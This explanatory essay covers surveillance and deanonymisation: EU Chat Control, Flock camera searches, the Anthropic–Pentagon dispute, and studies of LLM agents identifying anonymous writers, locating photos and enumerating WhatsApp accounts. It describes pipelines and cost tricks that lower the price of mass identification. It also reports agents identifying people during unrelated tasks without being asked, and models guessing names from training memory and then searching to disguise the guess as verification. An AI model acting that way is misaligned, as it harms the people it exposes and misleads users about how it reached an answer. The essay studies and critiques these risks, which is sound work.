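In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law on child sexual abuse, known to its critics as Chat Control, that would have extended scanning to encrypted messages. EU governments and the Parliament were still negotiating over it in early December 2026. Meanwhile, temporary rules let companies voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted, which the companies can read. The previous rules were due to lapse on 3 April 2026, as the IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned. In July the EU adopted new ones that last until April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan messages, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

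The negotiators disagree about which of the three methods the permanent law should allow. A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November gives their positions, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (anoni.net community, 2026). At least nine governments want companies to be free to use all three. Several others would allow searches for known and new images, and some would allow searches only for known ones. The Parliament wants to search for known images only, and only in the messages of specific users. A judge would have to approve each search, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

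The Parliament's position limits both whom companies scan and what they look for. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) treats these limits as independent. The choice of people sets the base rate. Suppose a court allows a company to run the hypothetical classifier above only on suspects, and one in 100 of their images is new abuse material. The same classifier's precision then rises from 0.1% to 91%.

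The Parliament would forbid running classifiers on suspects' messages and matching known images in everyone's messages, though on accuracy alone there is a case for allowing both. Its case against matching known images has to rest on privacy. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association makes that argument, saying that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily.

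Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, but Reuter reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The Bar Association fears that this would permit client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's own device before encrypting them. On 1 December, nearly 600 scientists published a letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considered an agreement far from certain. If they don't reach one, the temporary rules stay in force.

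### Searching cameras and records in ordinary words

When Jonas and Harper wrote, a pattern search needed either thousands of labelled examples or a programmer to specify the pattern. A language model can work from a sentence describing the pattern. It can also read free text, such as messages and police reports, and models that accept images can describe what a camera recorded.

Language models have made it cheap to read messages in bulk. Suppose that 300 million people each write 1,000 words a day. Reading all of it would take 2.5 million people, each reading 120,000 words a working day. A model that reads a million words for 20 cents could do it for $60,000 a day. The cost of reading everything used to keep strangers from reading most people's messages, but at that price it no longer would.

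Police already search camera networks this way. Flock Safety's cameras photograph passing vehicles for thousands of US police forces and other customers. Its FreeForm tool lets users search for a vehicle by describing it in ordinary words, such as a pickup with a ladder on its roof. An officer who has a witness's vague description but no number plate can use it to get a list of possible matches. This is useful, but the list will also include similar vehicles driven by innocent people.

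A search by description can also find people by their beliefs. WIRED found in 2024 that a word search of another company's license plate database returned photos of bumper stickers and of political signs outside people's homes.

The best-documented misuse of these networks involves much narrower searches. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that a police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, had used Flock cameras more than 200 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. Georgia's state investigators arrested the police chief of Braselton in November 2025 on charges that included stalking and misusing number-plate readers. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but documents released later showed that his deputies had opened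 a death investigation.

In each of these cases the searcher already knew whom he was looking for. Jonas and Harper recommend this kind of subject-based search, and it needed neither a language model nor an open-ended question. They would object that the two police chiefs had no legitimate reason to search. That is right, but it means that a narrow question doesn't prevent abuse if the network being searched covers the whole country and nobody checks the reason for a search.

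Officers have searched for groups of people too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed logs of more than 12 million Flock searches from December 2024 to October 2025, and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes at the protests. The EFF could find them only because the system records each search with a stated reason, which supports Taipale's case for audit logs, although the logs did not prevent the searches.

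### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department had a contract dispute over the use of AI for domestic surveillance. Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the wording. It refused on 26 February, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

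In a statement that day, Amodei said Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He objected that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

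The two sides may have meant different things by mass surveillance. If buying the records and searching them is lawful, a contract for any lawful use permits it, whatever the department currently intends. The department has a stronger argument about who should decide, because a company's contract terms are an odd place to settle what a government may do, and voters can't remove the company's executives.

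*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from carrying out tasks that government users had requested.

In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal. Two courts then reached different results in separate cases. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" and found them to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

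In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. These cases concern the government's treatment of a supplier, so they don't decide which searches of Americans' data are lawful.

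### Better models and cheaper searches

Wilde argues that better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can all reduce the false positives that come from scanning everyone. The terrorism example shows how much difference a better model could make. The table keeps the 1,000 plotters and assumes that the test still finds 99% of them:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
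| 1 in 100 | 3 million | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 77% |

The base rate is the same in every row, so a useful search is possible even when that rate is low. The rate determines how accurate the search has to be, and language models may come closer to that accuracy than the software of 2006 did. A model that reads a whole conversation can recognise that two people are discussing a film about a bombing, whereas a keyword search would flag them both.

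An agency could check part of this claim by running the model on the records of a million innocent people and counting the false alarms. It couldn't measure the misses nearly as well, because there are so few plotters to test on. Even if the model recognised all 10 plotters in a set of past cases, a 95% confidence interval would still include the possibility that it misses a quarter of plotters in general. The model may also have read news reports about those plots in training, which would give it the same hindsight that Asher had. So the shortage of examples that Jonas and Harper described still makes a model hard to test, even if the model no longer needs examples to learn from.

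When searches become easier to run, agencies may run more of them, which can cancel out the gain from greater accuracy. If the false positive rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, one search of a population of 300 million produces 30,000 false alarms instead of three million. But an agency that runs 100 such searches, each for a different rare crime, again produces three million false alarms and may put as many innocent people under suspicion as before.

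False alarms are also a problem only when the target is rare. A government that wants to list everyone who attended a large protest, or who criticised the government in private messages, is looking for something common. If one person in 50 attended the protest, even the original 99% test would be right about 67% of the people it flagged. A better model would make the list more accurate and so more dangerous to the people on it.

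## Finding people with language models

Many people who criticise a government or an employer online post publicly under a made-up username. Deanonymisation means working out their real names, and it used to require either well-organised data or a patient investigator.

In 2006 Netflix published customers' film ratings without their names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later showed that they could match some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They compared ratings and dates, and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. Their method couldn't use ordinary writing, which is most of what people post. An investigator could, but few usernames were worth the hours it took.

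Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to do the reading in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They kept their code and data private because others could have used them to identify users who really are anonymous.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The system has four stages. In the first, extraction, a language model reads someone's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as a profession, a city, a hobby or a fact mentioned in passing.

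The search stage works much like a face search. A model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and software finds the accounts with the closest numbers. This takes little enough computation to run on a large set of accounts, but it is imprecise. In one test on the discussion site Reddit, the right account ranked first for only about 60% of people, though it was among the top 15 for about 80%.

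In the reasoning stage, a language model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely account. In some of the tests, a stronger model then compared that account with the person being sought and judged whether they matched, so the search ended by verifying a single claim.

The second model works from the same posts as the first, so agreement between them isn't independent evidence, just as a witness who picks out a lookalike found by face search doesn't independently confirm the match. But false matches are easier to detect in text, because two profiles with the same city and profession may list graduation dates ten years apart, while two similar faces seldom show such a clear contradiction.

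The last stage, calibration, gives each proposed match a score, and whoever runs the search chooses a threshold. If a match scores below the threshold, the system returns no answer, which is called **abstention**. In some tests, the score was the model's stated confidence. In another, a model repeatedly chose the more plausible of two proposed matches, and these choices determined the ranking of all the matches. This method works only for someone searching for many people at once.

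### An agent with web access

Lermen and colleagues also tried a simpler method with no fixed gallery. They gave an AI agent a description of a person, drawn from that person's posts, and asked it to find the person's name on the web. They chose people who had revealed their identities, for example by linking to their LinkedIn page, so that they could check the agent's answers. They then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the descriptions.

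| People sought | Correctly named | Wrongly named | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Users of Hacker News, a technology forum | 226 of 338 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 13 of 25 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 9 of 36 | 1 | 25% | 90% |

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Many of the people discussing their careers had written about generic software topics without mentioning an employer or a project. The agent abstained on 26 of them, and nine of the ten names it gave were right.

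This search is open-ended, yet many narrower searches would be unlikely to match its accuracy. But it is hard to study because the researchers couldn't fix the number of people searched or adjust the threshold to see how recall and precision changed, both of which they did with the four-stage system.

### From LinkedIn to 89,000 accounts

The main test was to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts. A stalker or an employer might do the same to find the private opinions of someone whose name they already know. Every profile had a matching account, so this was a closed-set search. The table gives recall at three levels of precision.

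| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search stage alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Reasoning doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it tenfold at 99%, from 4.4% to 45.1%, so the check helped most when the searcher could tolerate the fewest errors. Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0% instead of 45.1% for what appears to be the same search and doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are far above 4.4%.

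The researchers then varied the number of accounts searched, keeping precision at 90%:

| Accounts searched | Search stage alone | With reasoning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 12.1% | 45.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 0% | 27.4% |

When the pool of candidate accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall with reasoning fell by 13 percentage points. As with faces, the search became harder much more slowly than the pool grew.

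The last two rows are projections. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their measurements and extended it, with recall falling about nine points for each tenfold increase in accounts. flyingpenguin's blog post *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy* objects that a denser gallery contains more near-matches, so performance could fall much faster than projected. The line fits all six measured sizes well, and a million accounts is only about 11 times the largest of them. A hundred million is more than 1,000 times the largest, so that projection is little more than a guess.

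### How much a person has written

Some people are far easier to find than others. In another test, the researchers used only comments about films. They split each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from the site's main film forum and one from smaller film forums, and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 8.5% of the users. The share was 3.1% for users whose two profiles had only one film in common, and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

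People's comments on all subjects reveal more about them. The researchers split other Reddit users' histories into earlier and later parts a year apart, as if each person had abandoned one account and opened another. The full system searched 10,000 later histories and matched 67% of people to their own at 90% precision, and 38% at 99%. A Netflix-style comparison of the forums each person used matched less than 1%.

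### When most people have no match

Everyone in those tests had a matching account. A real search would usually be open-set, meaning a match might not exist, since most people on LinkedIn have probably never posted on Hacker News.

Lermen and colleagues write the probability that a match exists as π, the Greek letter pi, which here has nothing to do with circles. Precision then depends on π and three rates:

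precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + π × wrong-guess rate + (1 − π) × FPIR)

The wrong-guess rate is the share of searches that return the wrong person when the person searched for does have a match. The paper calls this the "false match rate", but in face recognition that term means a rate per comparison of two faces, not per search. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) has its usual meaning.

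In an invented example, a system with a loose threshold has a recall of 40%, a wrong-guess rate of 2% and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%. With a strict threshold, the same system's recall falls to 9%, its wrong-guess rate to 0.1% and its FPIR to one in a million.

| Share of people with a match (π) | Precision, loose threshold | Precision, strict threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 95% | 99% |
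| 1 in 10 | 78% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 89% |

The loose setting fails the same way as the search for terrorists in the previous section. The strict setting avoids this by giving no answer for about nine in ten of the people it could have found. The people it names have posted a combination of facts so unusual that hardly anyone else could fit it.

Lermen and colleagues calculated from their divided Reddit histories that recall at 90% precision was about 9% even when the base rate, π, was one in 10,000. A system that abstains well would then be able to find the most identifiable people despite a very low base rate.

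The evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests. At 9% recall, a precision of 90% requires an FPIR of about one in a million, but the researchers estimated the FPIR from only 5,000 searches for people with no match. A single false positive in those searches would have limited precision to 33%, even with perfect recall, so they must have seen none at the threshold they used. With none in 5,000, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,700 at 95% confidence, which would reduce precision to about 1.5% at 9% recall.

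Under the same cautious assumption, the test supports 90% precision only if at least one in 18 of the people sought has a match. Confirming the stronger claim would take about three million searches for absent people with no false positives. The formula shows that a search can work when almost everyone sought is absent, but this system's error rate has not been proven low enough.

### Anthropic's published interviews

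Interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 provide a more realistic test, because the participants had not linked their words to their names. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic removed some identifying details before releasing the transcripts.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model with web search to look for publications that matched the research projects scientists described in interviews. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, the model linked seven to a publication with very high confidence, and Li accepted six of these links after reading the interview and the publication. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

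Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Participants could reasonably have thought they were anonymous.

Three further attempts followed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and they judged nine of those names correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of these pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. After repeated runs they kept 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 matches, including cases where the evidence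 only narrowed the interviewee to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

There is no list of the interviewees' real identities to check these counts against. Wen and Li generally required the same name to come up in at least three of four runs, which removes random mistakes, but a model can make the same plausible mistake every time. Confirming a match would mean asking the interviewee, which would intrude on someone who may have wanted to stay anonymous.

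### Names from a model's memory

Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit, so that they would know the right answers. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five named the right person about 48% of the time. In the six strongest, 18% to 45% of all the names offered were right. Of the names that the model marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were right. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking any of them, by keeping only the high-confidence ones.

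Wen and Li also recorded whether a model found a name by searching or searched for a name it had already guessed. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, guessed first in 22% of the interviews and found the name in the search results in 19%. The guesses came from the model's training data. When Wen and Li switched off web access, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people.

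So a model can use the web only to check a name that nobody gave it. Its query log would show searches for one particular person, which looks like verification, even though the user had asked an open question.

Newer models can recognise some writers from one piece of text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Iyyer, 2026) tested models without giving them web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

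Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training. Reviewers at such a conference publish a lot, so the 55% doesn't apply to someone who has written little online. For people who have written a lot, the model's memory works as a database of writers that nobody selected and nobody can inspect. The model's operator can't remove one writer's style the way police can delete an entry from a watchlist.

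### Identification without a request

Agents can identify people even when the user hasn't asked them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymous set of records, a second set that overlapped with it, and a harmless analysis task. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the correct person anyway in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers asked for an identification, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20.

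Ko and colleagues also reproduced two older privacy failures. In one, AOL published its users' search histories in 2006 with numbers in place of names. The researchers picked 40 histories with repeated references to the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access traced 10 of them to people whose public records fitted. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about illness, debt or divorce.

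The other repeated attack was the Netflix one, with a gallery of 1,000 customers. Given eight imprecise ratings, the old statistical method found the right customer 98% of the time, and the language models did about equally well. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right customer 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the old method and 53% for Claude 4.5. Language models therefore mostly save labour when the data is plentiful and well organised, and add more when the clues are few or buried in ordinary prose.

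### Careful users and false trails

The blog mainly criticizes Lermen and colleagues for testing on users who weren't hiding. A reader of the team's online summary, also called *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, raised the same point. Removing a link from a user's profile doesn't reproduce the caution of a whistleblower who has spent years avoiding any mention of his city or job.

Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured may be too high for ordinary users. They argue that the rate of wrong answers should still apply, because a well-calibrated system would not guess wrongly more often about these users.

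Wen and Li's results by occupation partly support this. On average, the models correctly named 51% of professors with high confidence but only 6% of actors, whose credits overlap with those of many colleagues. The error rate carried over between the groups, at roughly six confident wrong names per 100 interviews in each. But precision fell from 90% for professors to 48% for actors, because the models gave far fewer correct answers for actors. A searcher who expected 90% precision for actors would accuse many of the wrong people.

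Flyingpenguin also proposes a defence. If people scatter false details through their posts, such as a wrong city or an invented job, the matching should collapse. Wen and Li tried something similar on 143 of their interviews:

| Protection | Average share correctly named |
|---|---:|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking named people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
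| Instructing the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

False details more than halved the average and caused every model to fail in 44 of the interviews. But several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Wen and Li also had a list of each person's identifying details. Someone defending herself would have to guess which details matter, and she can't change old posts that others have copied. False details may also point to an unrelated real person.

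The instruction not to identify anyone worked best on average, though it had almost no effect on some models. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Someone running an open-weight model can leave the instruction out. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block such searches even on their own services, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. In their online summary, they are more hopeful about websites that limit bulk downloads of users' posts.

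### Everything about a named person

Language models can also gather information about someone whose name the searcher already knows. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from online sources anyone can query. They gave the agent and professional investigators the same kind of task, answering intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers. The agent did as well as the investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the costs at $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators.

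The full dossiers cost about $100 each and averaged 12,800 words. According to the same report, the researchers produced them for about 140 people, 89 of whom read theirs through and rated it. They rated accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. One dossier contained a home address deduced from an email domain that abbreviated the street name and house number. Another exposed an affair through a comparison of the dates of two relationships.

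These volunteers are better judges than the researchers who checked the Anthropic interviews, because they know the truth about themselves. Their ratings still don't give an error rate for individual statements, and a dossier that is mostly right can make its mistakes more believable.

The agent started with the person's name, so it didn't have to identify anyone. The search was still open-ended because nobody had specified which facts it should find. Choosing the person in advance, as verification does, limits a search only if the question is also chosen in advance.

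### Where a photo was taken

Language models that accept images can also use what a photo shows to work out where it was taken, even if the file contains no location data. Every photo was taken somewhere, so this search always has an answer, unlike a search for an account that may not exist.

In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Weidi Luo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photos of people in private or revealing settings. It placed 60% of the photos within a mile of where they were taken, using clues such as the street layout and the design of front gardens. Covering up the most useful clues made it less accurate. Also in 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on a set of 25 travel photos and found that OpenAI's best models did better than Google Lens, the image search tool many investigators use. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures probably understate what is possible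 now.

Fifty photos are too few for a precise rate, and a guess that is accurate to within a mile could still leave thousands of homes. But knowing the location leaves fewer people to search. If a photo shows that an anonymous writer lives in a town of 5,000 people, and nothing else is known about her, the chance that any given resident is the writer rises from one in 300 million to one in 5,000. Her profession and age may then be enough to identify her. The guessed location is also easy to check, because anyone can compare the photo with street-level pictures of the place.

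### From a face to a name

A photo that shows the person's face is a more direct way to identify them. Users of face search engines such as PimEyes used to have to read the web pages in the results to work out the name, but a language model can now do this for them.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined face search with a language model in a project called I-XRAY. They wore Meta's camera glasses and streamed the video to a computer. Software picked out faces and submitted them to PimEyes, a face search engine, and a language model read the resulting pages to find a name. The system then looked up the person's address and phone number on people-search sites. The students approached strangers and talked to them as if they had met before. They didn't release the software, and said they wanted to warn people.

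Meta responded that the glasses had no face recognition and that the same method would work with a photo from any camera. That is true, but people usually notice when a stranger points a phone at them, and the glasses look much like ordinary ones.

In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning to build face recognition into the glasses themselves. Meta was considering whether they should recognise only people the wearer was connected to on its services, or also strangers with public accounts. The same camera and software could either remind the wearer of an acquaintance's name or identify someone the wearer had never met.

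Clearview has also been testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (2026). This makes a false match more dangerous. If Clearview had the same false match rate as London's police cameras, about one in five billion comparisons, a search of its 70 billion images would return 14 pictures of other people on average. If an investigator picked one of them, the tool could supply that person's address, employer and friends. Even if these details were accurate, they wouldn't show that this was the person in the original photo.

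## How a checking tool becomes a search tool

Someone who can use a checking tool easily and as often as he likes can search by testing every candidate in turn. The tool only checks one claim at a time, but he ends up with an answer that nobody gave him. This is the main argument against drawing a sharp line between verification and search.

### Trying every phone number

WhatsApp tells users which of their contacts have accounts. The app sends the phone numbers in a user's address book to WhatsApp's servers, which check whether each number has an account. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on almost every mobile number in the world.

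The researchers began with 646 billion possible phone numbers in 245 countries. Austria accounted for 511 billion of these because its numbers vary in length. Austrian phone companies use only some blocks of numbers, so the researchers kept to those blocks, which reduced Austria's count to 480 million. Similar work on Indonesia helped bring the world total down to 63 billion.

The researchers then checked more than 100 million numbers an hour from one university server and five WhatsApp accounts. They found 3.5 billion accounts, about one for every 18 numbers tried, and could collect any profile pictures and texts that the owners had left public. An earlier team had needed 34 days to check 50.5 million American numbers, which would take about half an hour at the new rate.

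Even confirming that someone has a WhatsApp account can be dangerous. The researchers found active accounts in China, Myanmar and North Korea, which ban WhatsApp, and they warn that users there risk severe penalties.

These billions of checks didn't produce many false matches, because a phone number either has an account or doesn't. But a face check can match the wrong person, so someone who repeats it to run a search also gets the error rate of a search.

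### The price of a search

If a searcher checks everyone, the cost is the number of candidates times the price of a check. Suppose it costs five cents to have a strong language model carefully compare two people's posts. Checking a million candidates would cost $50,000, more than most stalkers could pay.

A cheap first filter removes nearly all of that cost. Lermen and colleagues, for example, used embeddings to narrow 89,000 Hacker News accounts to 100. An inexpensive model then chose one of the 100, and a more expensive model checked only that one. The table shows the same method applied to a million candidates, using invented prices.

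| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Careful check of everyone | 1,000,000 × $0.05 | $50,000 |
| Filter, then careful check of 100 | 1,000,000 × $0.00001 + 100 × $0.05 | $15 |
| Filter, cheap model picks one of 100, careful check of that one | 1,000,000 × $0.00001 + 100 × $0.001 + $0.05 | $10.15 |

If the $10 for the filter is the cost of preparing the million records, the searcher pays it only once. Each further search by the third method then costs about 15 cents.

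The filter lowers accuracy because later checks can't recover a correct match it discards. The Reddit shortlists, for example, left out about a fifth of the right accounts, which capped recall at 80%. The filter also reduces false matches by less than it reduces the number of candidates. It removes 999,900 candidates out of a million, but the 100 it keeps are those most similar to the person sought, so they are the most likely to pass the final check by mistake.

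Searching takes even fewer questions if the tool will answer questions about groups. Someone who can ask "is she in this half of the list?" and halve the remaining names each time needs only 20 answers to find one person among a million, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 1,048,576 names. A system that accepts a claim as loose as "he is somewhere in this database" can therefore be used to search quickly, even if it never provides a name itself.

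### What keeps a check from becoming a search

The simplest protection is a limit on attempts. If a random face has a one in a million chance of unlocking a phone, as Apple estimates, a thief who shows five random faces to a stolen phone has about a one in 200,000 chance of unlocking it before it requires a passcode. Without the limit, the thief would have an even chance after about 693,000 faces.

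A limit on lookups has to count how many different accounts a user checks. Gegenhuber and colleagues put 50,000 phone numbers into each query, so a cap on queries alone would have done little. A strict cap would also have hurt ordinary users, whose apps repeatedly check the same friends' numbers. WhatsApp instead began estimating how many different accounts each user has checked since creating their own, and the researchers confirmed that its new limits worked by early October 2025.

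Such a limit makes it harder, but not impossible, to search every number. If each account could check 10,000 numbers, trying all 63 billion would take 6.3 million accounts. But the limit does little to protect people from someone who already has their numbers. A stalker needs only one check to find out whether his former partner uses WhatsApp, and an employer with 500 staff needs 500.

Requiring the person to be present makes it harder to use a checking tool for search. A passport gate can check only the people who walk up to it, so its operator can't try a million candidates without a million travellers. Consent can have the same effect if the person has to do something for each check, rather than having agreed to a policy years before.

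Users can keep control of their data. Face ID's template stays on the phone, so Apple has no central collection of faces to query. The messaging service Signal encrypts each user's name and picture with a key that the user's app generates and shares only with contacts the user has messaged. Signal can't read the names or pictures, so someone who collected every profile from its servers couldn't search them either.

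Logging queries doesn't make a search any harder. It adds a risk of punishment, but only if somebody reads the logs. The WhatsApp researchers made no attempt to hide and sent every query from the same identifiable university address. WhatsApp didn't block them, apart from one temporary ban that they attributed to their own mistake. They had first reported the weak limits to WhatsApp's owner, Meta, in September 2024, but serious discussions began only a year later, when they were about to publish. WhatsApp replied that the researchers had collected information users had made public, that messages had remained private, and that it was already developing some of the new defences.

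### Practical obscurity

For most of history, public records took a lot of work to search, which protected the people in them. US lawyers call this protection **practical obscurity**, a phrase the government used in a 1989 case about an FBI file. A television reporter wanted the criminal record of Charles Medico. A state crime commission had said that organised crime controlled his family's company, which had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman.

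The reporter argued that Medico could have little privacy in arrests and convictions already on public record. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by visiting courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The FBI could therefore refuse to release the summary, even though each entry in it might be public somewhere.

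The ruling concerned what the government had to hand over under a freedom of information law. It didn't stop anyone from compiling the same facts from public sources, but that took so much work at the time that the question rarely came up. Suppose a researcher needs 50 hours at $40 an hour to compile one person's history. That is $2,000 per person, or $2 billion for a million people. At $2 per person, which is within the range Lermen and colleagues paid per attempt to identify someone, a million people would cost $2 million.

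Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under made-up names. They argue that language models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but far more cheaply. They don't argue that the models notice things the investigator would miss.

Cheap search weakens only part of the Court's reasoning. The justices relied partly on the information being hard to get, pointing out that nobody would need to ask the FBI for a summary if the information were freely available. Once a model can assemble that summary for a few dollars, somebody could argue that there is no privacy left to protect. But the justices also recognised that a compilation can harm a person's privacy more than its separate entries do. That is still true when the compilation costs little to make, and more people will then be able to do the harm.

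Obscurity was never an ideal protection, since the difficulty of searching deters reporters as well as stalkers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the 1989 case, complains that the idea has had "far-reaching effects" on journalists' access to records. Obscurity hindered journalists with a reasonable subject, such as Medico's alleged links to defence contracts, but it never stopped a wealthy company from paying investigators to look into an ordinary employee. Easier search helps reporters too, but they have far fewer targets than fraudsters do.

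### Who pays for a wrong match

The person running a search often loses little when it returns the wrong person. Suppose that acting on a correct match gains him an amount G, and acting on a wrong one costs him C. The search pays for itself if its precision is above this level:

break-even precision = C ÷ (G + C)

Any harm to the person wrongly matched is missing from the formula unless somebody makes the searcher pay for it. Some invented amounts show how much this matters:

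| Searcher | Gain from a correct match | Cost to the searcher of a wrong match | Break-even precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudster who sends a message to each match | $200 | $0.10 | 0.05% |
| Police force that bears only its own wasted work | $10,000 | $1,000 | 9% |
| Police force that also pays for the harm of a wrongful arrest | $10,000 | $100,000 | 91% |

A fraudster can profit even if 1,999 of every 2,000 matches are wrong, because most of the people wrongly matched will ignore his message. A stalker who knows what his victim looks like can check the photos on 20 possible accounts and rule out the wrong ones. If he still picks the wrong woman, she suffers for his mistake when he turns up at her door.

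Low precision therefore limits lawful use more than abuse. Raising precision from 10% to 90% would save the fraudster about 89 cents per victim, since he would need just over one message instead of ten. For a police force that has to compensate people it wrongly arrests, the same improvement would take the tool from useless to nearly worthwhile. Developers who cite a search tool's frequent mistakes as a reason not to worry about stalkers are relying on weak protection.

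However, institutions don't necessarily suffer from their own errors. Angela Lipps, for example, has had to sue over her arrest in the Fargo fraud case. The US Supreme Court noted in 1989 that FBI records sometimes included information about other people with similar names. An employer who rejects an applicant because of such a mistake can hire someone else, and the applicant may never find out why she was rejected, so the employer can tolerate low precision almost as easily as a fraudster can.

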